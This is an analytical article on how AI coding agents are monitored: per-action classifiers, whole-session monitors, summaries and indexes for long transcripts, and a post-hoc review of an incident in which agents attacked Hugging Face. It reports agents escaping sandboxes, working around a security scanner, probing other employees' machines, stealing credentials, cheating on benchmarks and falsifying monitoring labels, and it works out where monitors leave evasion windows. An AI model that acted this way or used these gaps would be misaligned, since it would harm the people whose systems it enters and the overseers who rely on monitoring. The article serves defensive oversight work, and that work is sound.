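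The commands were also easy to judge in one respect, since each was clearly dangerous, whereas most of the classifier's misses in the March test depended on whether the user had consented. The testers had little to lose because the code was not theirs. An engineer who reads every command before it touches a live database would presumably catch far more than 13.6%, though few people seem to work that way, given the 97% approval rate in ordinary use. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in the study, which a full comparison would need.

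A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work.

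### False alarms over a long session

A false-positive rate of 0.4% seems negligible for one action. Over 1,000 checked actions it produces an average of four false alarms, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, half of all sessions would have their first false alarm by the 173rd checked action. Using the first stage alone would produce 85 false alarms in the same ten-hour session, about one every seven minutes. Anthropic does not state whether its 10,000 test actions included file reads and other actions exempt from checking. If they did, the rate per checked action is higher than 0.4%.

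The errors are unlikely to be independent. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated denials for one destination usually mean that the classifier lacks some context. If a company's internal package server is missing from the list of trusted systems, for example, the classifier may block every attempt to use it. False alarms would then be concentrated in a few sessions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a denial of any kind. Independent errors at a rate of 0.4% per action would produce that figure in sessions of only about 26 checked actions.

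### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the restriction. A single false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry. If every block ended the session, a ten-hour session would hardly ever finish.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4% of checked actions, three in a row would occur in about one session in 16,000, and 20 would take an average of 5,000 checked actions. When false alarms share a cause, such as the missing package server, three in a row can happen within minutes.

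There may be no one around to answer the prompt. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. The agent had worked until 5 a.m. If a session like that runs in an ordinary terminal and reaches the limit at 11 p.m., it waits until someone returns.

Sessions that run without a user interface cannot pause to ask a user what to do. In March, Claude Code ended these sessions when they reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working, although the blocked action does not run. A cluster of false alarms therefore does not end an overnight job. However, an agent that tends to overstep can also keep trying, and the classifier may wrongly allow any of its attempts. If the classifier misses 17% of such attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance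 that at least one of five gets through is 61%.

Claude Code also denies an action when the server returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out. According to Anthropic's error guide, auto mode stops the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict, and a session without a user interface ends with an error. When a conversation is too long for the classifier, Claude Code compacts it, prompts the user or refuses to run the action, so the context limit delays or stops the work but does not let an action run unchecked.

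### The evasion window

Because the agent waits for each verdict, auto mode's evasion window comes from the actions exempt from checking. An edit inside the project takes effect without the classifier reading it first, so the window stays open until a person or another monitor reviews the change. The edit may appear in the classifier's input when it checks a later command, but only after the file has changed.

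If a share e of the unwanted actions is exempt and the classifier misses a share m of the others, auto mode as a whole misses

e + (1 − e)·m.

If m is 17% and a tenth of the unwanted actions are exempt, 25% of the unwanted actions get through. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of all actions were edits that skipped the classifier. If the same share of unsafe actions skipped it, then with m at 70.3% the formula gives 81%, which matches the overall rate they measured. A better classifier would lower m but would not change the exempt share.

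The classifier applies the same checks to the work of subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task. It reviews the assignment before the subagent starts, each action that is not exempt, and the subagent's whole record at the end. The final review happens after the actions have taken effect, so a flag only adds a warning to the subagent's report. For the main agent, the classifier judges one pending action at a time, so harm that shows only across several harmless-looking steps can pass every check.

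Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. An engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand whenever a session touches live infrastructure. The testers' results suggest keeping such reviews few and short, since those who had already answered 50 requests caught only about one dangerous command in 20.

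## Monitoring the whole session: OpenAI's long-horizon model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, trained the model further, and built a monitor that follows the whole session, whereas Claude Code's auto mode judges one pending action at a time. OpenAI then restored limited access. It described the case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20.

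### Harm spread over many steps

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from outside systems, and then posted its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

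In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on and tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it worked around the scanner over several steps. According to OpenAI, each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome. The company concludes that overseers must ask not only whether each action is allowed but also "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

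The model wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was avoiding the scanner. Auto mode's classifier would not have seen these statements, though they were the clearest evidence of what the agent was doing. A monitor that reads the full transcript can use such statements, but it can also be misled by false ones.

Harm can also build up when the agent isn't trying to get around a restriction. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants a summary of customer feedback sent to the team. The agent searches the customer records, reads some emails, saves the material to a working file and sends the summary through an outside email service. The message contains raw customer data. Reading the records and sending an email are both normal parts of the task, but together they cause the leak.

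The evidence for this kind of harm can cover much of a session. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents cheat on machine-learning tasks by taking shortcuts to a high score. Two judge models cited the steps that supported their verdicts, and in sessions that both judged to be cheating, these steps covered a median of 31.2% of the session. The median rose to 52.3% for one task in which the submitted code never revealed the cheating, so the judges had to rely on the agent's conduct during the session. However, the judges were reviewing finished sessions, and a real-time monitor might recognize the pattern sooner.

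### Pausing the session

OpenAI's monitor checks the transcript as it grows for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who then reviews the agent's actions and can let it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor has intervened.

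When harm builds up over many steps, it may be unclear which action to block. A monitor could block the email in the customer-data example, but the agent would still have the data and the instruction to share it. It could then try another route, as OpenAI's model did after the scanner blocked it. A monitor that checks actions one at a time could miss any new attempt, whereas pausing the session after the first attempt prevents the rest unless the user resumes it.

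Pausing also wastes less work than ending the session. The files and history remain, so a false alarm only delays the work until the user responds. In an overnight session, that delay can still be several hours.

False pauses become more likely as the monitor makes more reviews. Suppose it wrongly pauses a harmless session in 1% of reviews. Over a 1,000-step session, a review every 50 steps makes 20 reviews, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pause is

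1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

If errors were independent, reviewing after every step would make a false pause almost certain. The chance is probably lower because successive reviews cover mostly the same text and tend to make the same errors.

The arrangement also depends on the user's judgment. Claude Code's users approved more than nine in ten permission requests, and people who have seen several false pauses may resume their sessions just as automatically. Pauses should be much rarer than permission requests, so users have more reason to look closely at each one. OpenAI has not published how often users resumed a paused session, or how often they were right to do so.

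### The replay test

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of the internal settings in which the model had misbehaved, and ran the model in them again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, meaning actions that went against what the user or OpenAI wanted. OpenAI reports that all the missed ones were of low severity, and gives three examples:

- The model started a second coding-agent session with a permissive setting that it did not need.
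- After noticing that a computing resource had disappeared, it explored other machines belonging to its user and tried, without success, to enter some belonging to other employees.
- When its commands stopped responding, it tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect.

The last example was harmless partly by luck. If the command had run, it could have destroyed work in progress, so a low rating reflects what happened more than what the model attempted.

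The replay was an inexact before-and-after comparison. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not have attempted the same actions again, because its behaviour is partly random and the recreated settings were imperfect. OpenAI had also built the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the test provides little evidence about how they would handle unfamiliar failures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his Substack, thezvi, objected that OpenAI had not explained why its earlier system caught the problem only after it had happened, or how the new one would catch unanticipated behaviour.

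Mowshowitz also argued that the monitor catches attempts without removing the model's motive for making them. OpenAI did try to change the model's behaviour. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the main problem. The scanner case supports him, since the model wrote that it was working around the restriction.

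OpenAI did not publish the number of sessions it replayed or the share of misaligned actions caught before and after the change. It also gave no rate for false pauses, although it called the monitor's first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It did not disclose the monitor's delay, cost or underlying model, how often the monitor reads the session, or whether the agent waits for it. Rereading a long session is expensive, and the transcript may not fit in the monitor's context window, but OpenAI does not describe how it handles either problem.

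By July 20, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out circumventions that went undetected. In August, OpenAI said it already monitored long-running sessions, among other areas, and described an expansion of its monitoring.

### Judging steps and sessions on the same data

Dhodapkar and Pishori measured how much a monitor gains from knowing about the rest of the session. They compared three monitors on 72 test sessions, 38 of which ended in a violation. Two used a small Claude model to judge each step, one from the step alone and the other with the three most recent actions. The third kept a short running record of the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. This monitor then used earlier sessions of the same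 type to estimate how likely a violation was within the next few steps.

| The monitor uses | Violating sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| the current step | 20 of 38 (52.6%) | 13 of 34 (38.2%) |
| the current step and recent actions | 22 of 38 (57.9%) | 16 of 34 (47.1%) |
| a running record of the session | 36 of 38 (94.7%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |

Much of the third monitor's advantage may come from knowing the type of task. Across the experiment's 357 sessions, 180 of the 186 violations occurred in data-handling and communication tasks, and only 20 sessions of those two types were harmless. Flagging every session of those types without reading it would catch 97% of the violations and flag 12% of the harmless sessions, about the same as the monitor. The rules that updated the running record also helped define what counted as a violation, which gave this monitor a further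 advantage.

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, studied sessions in which agents used only legitimate tools but departed from the user's task. They tried nine ways of scoring single steps, including by the model's uncertainty and by how well the evidence supported the step. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The best step-level score reached 73.5%. When a language model scored whole sessions on whether the agent had kept to its role, its goal and the available evidence, the AUC was between 97.5% and 98.9%.

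That comparison changed both the amount of text and the questions put to the model, so the extra text may not account for the whole gain. In a separate test, He and colleagues used existing safety judges that read one step, three steps or the full record to find agents that appeared to be working properly but left required parts unfinished, relied on weak evidence or carried on after the job was done. All three judges scored close to zero on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Reading more did not help because the judges checked for general safety risks and had no clear account of what the user had authorized. An operator should therefore keep the user's original instructions in the monitor's input, even after the agent has compacted them out of its own context.

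More history can even make a monitor slightly worse. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested a language-model judge on 1,278 coding sessions, half of which contained a violation:

| The judge reads | Recall | Caught sessions flagged within three steps of the violation's start | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| the current step | 58% | 52% | 0.51 seconds |
| five preceding steps as well | 62% | 59% | 0.71 seconds |
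| all preceding steps as well | 60% | 55% | 0.85 seconds |

Felicia and colleagues attribute the drop in the last row to irrelevant early steps that dilute the signal. The differences are small, and the test favored a short memory because each violation began at one identifiable step and no session had more than 20 steps. Still, the result suggests that a monitor should give recent steps more attention than earlier ones.

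The sessions in the other two experiments were also short, averaging about eight steps, so none of the three experiments shows how well a monitor can judge a 1,000-step session. Felicia and colleagues did find that longer sessions were harder to monitor, even within their narrow range of lengths. Among the sessions that were caught, the share flagged within three steps fell from 71% for sessions of three to eight steps to 47% for those of 15 to 20.

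Some harm is spread over several sessions, and a monitor that reads each session separately can miss it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that carries information between sessions, including sessions from different user accounts. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, it caught 65.8% of the misuse, while a standard monitor caught 55%.

### The evasion window

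For a monitor that follows the whole session, the evasion window consists of the steps taken before the pattern becomes recognizable, plus the monitor's lag. If the harmful sequence begins at step a, becomes recognizable at step b, and the agent takes d more steps before the pause, the window is

(b − a) + d

steps long. Reading more often shortens d but does nothing about b − a, which depends on the behaviour and on how readily the monitor raises an alarm.

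The monitor that He and colleagues built shows how the sensitivity matters. At each step, it scores how far the agent has departed from the task, and it adds this score, u, to a running total that fades over time:

sₜ = γ·sₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and every step departs from the task by 0.1. The total then passes an alarm threshold of 0.5 at the seventh step. A threshold of 0.3 would trigger the alarm at the fourth step, but brief, harmless detours would also cause more false alarms.

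A pause prevents harm only if it takes effect before the harmful action. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026), a study of monitors for agents that operate phones, gives the example of a payment. The agent looks up the right recipient's number at step 2, selects a different recipient at step 6 and confirms the transfer at step 9. The monitor can recognize the problem at step 6 and must intervene before step 9. In the NanoGPT case, the model spent an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox. A review every half hour would have fallen within that search at least once, though the pattern may not have been clear by then.

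In the customer-data example, sending the email is both the first clear sign of the leak and the leak itself, so a monitor that trails by even one step is too late. Either the agent has to wait for the monitor's verdict before acting, or the monitor has to predict the violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor gave 3.7 steps of warning on average, but predicting harm means sometimes stopping agents that would have done nothing wrong.

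*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models time an intervention. It marked two points in each of 1,139 simulated sessions: the first visible sign of danger and the point at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. The best of 16 models, GPT-4o, stopped between the two points and correctly identified the risk in 40.7% of sessions. It stopped before any sign of danger in 31.1% and too late in 0.7%. On average, the 16 models stopped too early in 46.6% of sessions. A monitor that can pause a session would interrupt many sessions needlessly if it made such errors. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

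## Transcripts too long for the monitor: segments, summaries and indexes

In the ten-hour example, the transcript outgrows a one-million-token window at step 500. A monitor can become unreliable well before then, because language models find and combine facts less accurately as their input grows. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found this on deliberately simple tasks, such as copying out a series of repeated words. The decline can be steep on harder tasks. On LOCA-bench, which tests agents in environments of increasing size, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96.0% when the description of the environment took up 8,000 tokens and 14.7% when it took up 256,000 (cited in *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026).

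### Accuracy by length

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured the effect on 15 configurations of small safety classifiers, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. They placed a short harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text and recorded how often each classifier still flagged the whole:

| Length of the input in words | Average recall | Recall of the steadiest classifier, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B |
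|---|---|---|
| 256 | 73% | 84% |
| 1,024 | 61% | 82% |
| 4,096 | 44% | 81% |
| 16,384 | 31% | 79% |
| 32,768 | 23% | 69% |

The longest inputs are about 44,000 tokens, or 22 steps of the ten-hour session. On average, the classifiers flagged harmless text about as often as before, so an operator who watched only the false-positive rate would not have noticed the problem.

Most of the loss came from dilution by harmless text. Average recall fell by 51 percentage points when Chen, Wu and Hu filled the rest of the long inputs with harmless text, but by 18 when they filled it with copies of the harmful passage. In the six classifiers whose internals they examined, the weight given to the harmful passage shrank three- to fivefold as the harmless text grew. Those classifiers' recall fell from 84% to 49% when the filler was source code, which is closer to an agent's transcript. Dilution can also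 weaken activation probes.

Large models also judge agents less accurately when transcripts are long. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find the decisive error in failed agent runs, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best of eight methods, which was the paper's own, found the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. Part of that drop occurs because a longer run has more steps to choose from. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in the longest quarter of its transcripts. Accuracy at finding the first error fell more than accuracy at grading individual steps, and the strongest models generally lost less accuracy than small open ones.

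Longer transcripts barely harm some monitors. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested seven models on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. The monitor compared two runs of the same request to decide whether an assistant had leaked another customer's data. As the sessions grew, two models lost up to 39 percentage points, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to nine. Results on short sessions did not predict which models would get worse, so an operator has to test a monitor at the lengths it will read.

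A model may lose track of a long history without showing any sign of it. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models had to track a changing state for 100 turns. With the full history in the input, accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns, but the answers stayed coherent and even became more stable. Models that received a verified summary of the current state kept their accuracy. A shorter input can therefore work better than a complete one if it contains the right facts.

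### Overlapping segments

A monitor can handle a long transcript by cutting it into segments, judging each separately and combining the verdicts. Cutting at fixed token intervals can separate an action from its result. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, the CodeArts Model Team (2026) avoids this by cutting at the first safe point between a minimum and a maximum length, for example just after a tool result. A model then scores the segment and writes a short note on the state of the run, which goes into the prompt for the next segment. At the end, a model reads the scored descriptions of all the segments and judges the run as a whole. The team used this method to select training data, so its results do not show how much misconduct the method would catch.

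Two other experiments did measure the benefit. Chen, Wu and Hu split long inputs into segments of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole input if the classifier flagged any segment. At 32,768 words, this raised the average F1 score of six classifiers from 40% to 79%. Deng and colleagues gave the model each segment in full with summaries of all the others, and the model found the exact error in 52.7% of runs, compared with 44.6% without segments. This method would help a real-time monitor less, because it would not yet have summaries of later segments.

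If each segment has w tokens and overlaps the previous one by v, the monitor reads w tokens to advance by w − v. A transcript of N tokens therefore costs about

N·w/(w − v)

tokens to read. For the two-million-token session, with segments of 90,000 tokens and an overlap of 10,000, that is 2.25 million tokens in 25 segments. With 3,000 tokens of instructions per segment, the input costs about $18.60 on Fable 5.2 or $0.23 on Haiku 5.5, without caching. An overlap of half a segment would raise the reading to four million tokens.

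Very short segments reduce dilution, but the instructions have to be repeated for each one. At 512 words per segment, the session would have about 2,930 segments and need nearly nine million tokens of instructions, more than four times the length of the transcript. More segments also mean more chances for a false alarm, as more frequent reviews do.

The main loss is the connection between distant events. With an overlap of 10,000 tokens, events that span no more than five steps always appear together in at least one segment. For a longer span of d tokens, up to the segment length w, the chance of this is (w − d)/(w − v), where v is the overlap. The chance is 50% for events 25 steps apart and zero beyond 45 steps. If the agent copies customer records into a working file at step 100 and emails the file at step 900, the two actions fall in different segments, and each looks ordinary on its own.

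Repeating the user's original instructions in every segment lets the monitor connect a rule with a violation late in the transcript. Other connections between segments depend on the notes carried forward or the final combining step, and both can use only recorded facts.

This kind of monitor starts reading a segment only when the segment is complete. In the example, a new segment ends every 40 steps, so an action can go unread for up to 24 minutes, plus the time the monitor takes to read. If the harm is visible only when facts from two segments are combined, the evasion window lasts until the combining step. If the segment reports omit one of those facts, the window never closes.

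### Hierarchical summaries

Summaries can bring distant events into the same prompt. Anthropic used them to monitor computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain that a classifier that judged one interaction at a time was insufficient. A single request to click a button on a website looks the same whether it comes from a developer testing the site or a click farm defrauding advertisers.

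The system works in two stages. First, a model summarizes each interaction, meaning a prompt and Claude's response to it. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. Its summary uses a few hundred tokens to describe what the user wanted and any effects in the real world. Second, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, analyses possible harms, assigns a harm level and cites representative interactions.

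The citations allow people to check the report. A reviewer who agrees that the report suggests a violation reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The instructions describe known harms, but the model must also flag clearly harmful conduct outside the list. This allowed the system to catch attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions did not specifically cover.

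Anthropic's staff compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. Those are good results for a 2024 model, but a long session needs many summaries, which raises the chance of an error. If a monitor summarized the ten-hour session in 25 pieces and 2% of such summaries were incomplete, the chance of at least one being incomplete would be about 40%. Sumers and colleagues also measured precision and recall for the harm levels in the reports but did not publish the figures.

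To apply the method to a single session, a monitor would summarize segments instead of separate interactions, then summarize the summaries. If each level shrinks the text by a factor r, the monitor reads N tokens at the first level, N/r at the second, N/r² at the third, and so on. The total approaches

N + N/r + N/r² + … = N·r/(r − 1).

The summarizer also writes about N/(r − 1) tokens, which cost more per token than the reading. For two million tokens, leaving out the instructions:

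| Each level shrinks the text by | Tokens read | Tokens written | Fable 5.2 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.22 million | 222,000 | $26.67 | $0.33 |
| 20 | 2.11 million | 105,000 | $21.05 | $0.26 |
| 100 | 2.02 million | 20,000 | $16.97 | $0.21 |

Most of the cost comes from the first reading of the transcript, so stronger compression saves little. Raising the compression factor from 20 to 100 would save about $4 on Fable and leave only 20 tokens for each step at the first level.

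A summarizer may omit a detail that becomes important later. For example, a summary might leave out the path of a file copied at step 100 because it looks routine, but the path becomes important when the agent emails the file at step 900. If each relevant detail has a 90% chance of surviving each level of summary, and omissions are independent, the probability that two details both survive two levels is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Links from each summary to the original text help a reviewer investigate a suspicion, but only if the summary includes enough information to prompt one.

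The evasion window lasts until the monitor has summarized the relevant pieces and read the summaries together. With hourly summaries and one report at the end, a pattern from the first hour could go undetected for nine hours. Details that no summary mentions are missed unless a person or another monitor goes back to the transcript. Anthropic used its reports to find accounts to warn or ban, and a delay matters less for that than when an agent is about to delete a database.

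### A live record the monitor can query

A monitor can also keep a structured record of the session and look up what it needs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, of Salesforce AI Research, built a program that keeps such a record for coding agents. It appends every event to a log, with a digital fingerprint of messages and tool results that reveals later changes to the text. It uses each event to update a set of fields, including the current goal, unfinished tool calls, the files the agent has touched, and facts found in tool results along with their sources. It presents these fields as a web page for people or as a short text for a model.

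The program does the updating with ordinary computation, without a language model, and processed 104 megabytes of transcripts in 0.4 seconds. When later events change the meaning of earlier ones, it adds a corrected digest and marks the old one as superseded. This happens, for example, when the program can recognize an interrupted turn only after the user's next message.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested the record with 70 factual questions about 12 real sessions, which had a median length of about six million tokens. The questions included which tool the agent had used most and what the user had last requested. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 48% when it read the last 100,000 characters of the raw transcript and 87% when it read the record, which took about a fourteenth as many input tokens. The older and smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 85% with the record. The gain was largest on questions about the whole session,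 such as listing the files touched, where Sonnet's score rose from 13% to 100%.

The comparison's design favoured the record, because the record's fields covered the questions by design and the raw excerpt contained only about 1% of a typical transcript. In a separate test where Sonnet also had a condensed log of the whole session, the record's lead shrank from 39 points to 25. None of the questions concerned misconduct, but a field such as the list of files touched could still help a monitor notice that an agent had left its assigned folder. A simple rule could check this without a language model.

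Reading the record is cheap. Sonnet's input averaged about 4,750 tokens per session. Reading that much after every step of the ten-hour example would take a monitor on Fable 4.75 million tokens and cost $38. Checking every ten steps would cost $3.80. Some facts appear only in prose, so a model has to extract them. In a small test, a small model did this for about two cents per run, but a stronger model's safety filter refused 37 of 85 batches of harmless machine output. A monitor should mark refused batches as unread so that nobody mistakes a gap in the record for a period when nothing happened.

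A model can also search a log to answer questions that nobody planned for. In the system that Lin and colleagues built, a model writes short programs that search the log, fetch exact passages by address and compute over them. Only the results enter the model's context. The system scored 73.1% on questions about histories of ten million tokens and 86.7% on LOCA-bench's 256,000-token tasks, where the best published agent scored 37.4 points lower. The system also keeps an index of short headlines with addresses to remind the model of events no longer in its context, and it merges older headlines so that the index grows slowly.

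A search returns only what matches the monitor's query, but some questions need every record. In one of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's tests, an agent had to follow a chain of 120 files and add up a number from each. Agents that retrieved the ten most relevant earlier steps failed all ten attempts. Agents with the full history in context succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts, and agents with a record that kept a running total succeeded in all 30. A monitor would face the same problem if it had to decide whether 120 small purchases together exceeded a budget.

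The running total helped only because it matched the task. When the numbers had to be alternately added and subtracted, agents with the record solved 3 of 10 chains of 60 files, while agents with the full history solved 6. The samples are small, but agents with the record clearly did worse because it kept a plain sum, which was useless for that task. People who choose the fields in a monitor's record therefore have to anticipate which quantities will reveal harm.

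The evasion window can be very short when a field captures the conduct, since a rule can run as soon as the program logs the event. The window can be zero if the agent waits while the rule checks the proposed action. If no field captures the conduct, the window stays open until the monitor runs the right query, which may never happen.

### What agents' own context management shows

Researchers have measured summaries and shortened histories mostly in agents that manage their own context. In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues compared two ways of shortening the history on 500 software repairs. One replaced tool results older than the latest ten turns with a placeholder but kept the agent's reasoning and actions. The other had a model summarize the older turns. With the strongest model they tested, the results were:

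| History the agent received | Repairs solved | Cost per repair |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 53.4% | $1.29 |
| old tool results hidden | 54.8% | $0.61 |
| older turns summarized | 53.8% | $0.64 |

Summarizing did not consistently beat hiding old results on any of the five model configurations. With Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, both methods lowered the share of tasks solved, from 40.4% to 36.4% with hiding and to 31.4% with summaries. The savings also depend on caching, since Yang and colleagues found that hiding old results can raise the total cost when cached tokens are cheap.

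Hiding tool results would shorten a monitor's input too, as it does for auto mode's classifier. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. At that share, removing them would cut the two-million-token transcript to about 320,000 tokens. *CliffCompaction* measured a share of 56%, which would leave 880,000 tokens, still few enough for a one-million-token window. The monitor would still see the agent's actions, which are mainly what it has to judge.

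The finding about accuracy applies less well to monitors. An agent can reopen a hidden file, and its score depends only on whether the final code works. But a monitor may need an old result as evidence, for instance that a file contained private data or that the agent had read a warning before it continued. A monitor that hides old results should be able to fetch them from the log.

Other methods discard much of what a monitor needs. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a system that removes finished actions from the agent's context first, because their effects remain in the files. One agent used it to complete 89 tasks in a single session of 80 million tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. But a monitor that has to judge how the agent changed a file needs the record of those actions, even if the agent can work without it.

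Compaction can also introduce errors. Semenov and Dorofeev point out that a summary may omit or invent facts and that a reader cannot detect this from the summary alone. A summary also tends to lose the chain from a tool result to the decision it prompted. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *Slipstream*, a study of compaction that compared paired continuations of a run and found that such errors surfaced within three steps in 88 to 100% of cases. An agent acts on its summary, so a mistake may soon cause a visible failure, but a mistake in a monitor's summary may only produce a wrong verdict, which nobody notices unless someone checks it against the transcript.

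Some of these errors have simple causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp first limited their summaries to about 400 words, and agents failed all six attempts at chains of 30 and 60 files. Without the limit, the agents succeeded in seven of ten attempts. In other runs, the live record contained the correct total, but the agent added the latest file again because the record did not show which files it already covered. Adding that information fixed all five failures. A monitor's notes should likewise include the last step they cover and whether the summarizer ran out of room.

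### Why the agent should not write the monitor's summary

An agent that compacts its context already writes summaries, and giving them to the monitor would save money. But the agent writes them to continue its own work, and they may omit both a rule and the action that broke it. A monitor that reads only the summary would have no evidence of the violation.

The agent may also misreport what it did. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published case studies of frontier models from several developers, including one in which models falsified AI-monitoring labels. Semenov and Dorofeev's system relies on the agent to mark each stretch of work as exploration or action, and a wrong mark, even if accidental, changes what the system deletes first. The agent also writes the headlines in Lin and colleagues' index, so a monitor that adopted the design would need to write its own.

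A separate summarizer that works from the original log avoids dependence on the agent's own summary. False statements in the transcript can still mislead it, though, and it may adopt the agent's viewpoint after reading the agent's reasoning at length. The agent's summary is still useful as a set of claims to check. If the agent claims that it changed only test files, a program can compare that claim with the list of files in the live record, and a mismatch is a good reason to read the original steps. If the monitor reads only the agent's summaries, it never sees what the agent leaves out, and the agent controls the size of the evasion window.

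## Review after the fact: the Hugging Face break-in

A reviewer who starts after an agent has finished doesn't have to keep up with it, so they have time to read the original transcript instead of a summary, and to reread it whenever a new question comes up. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, worked this way in the summer of 2026, after agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

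The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant each one to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They ran commands on its servers and took credentials, private data and source code. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on the public GPT-5.6 Sol.

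### From the first escape to discovery

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on the same day as METR's, supplies most of the dates:

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of the activity |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert about an ExploitGym run; staff investigate and let the run continue |
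| July 5 | After a second alert, staff take a compromised internal service offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 10, 09:41 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
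| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident |

The alert on July 19 came eleven and a half days after agents regained internet access and eight days after they first took data from Hugging Face. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert, and OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face only when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service.

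The evasion window also stays open after an alert until somebody acts on it. On July 19, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including security credentials, on its systems. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and to an earlier message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

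### Why the usual monitors were not running

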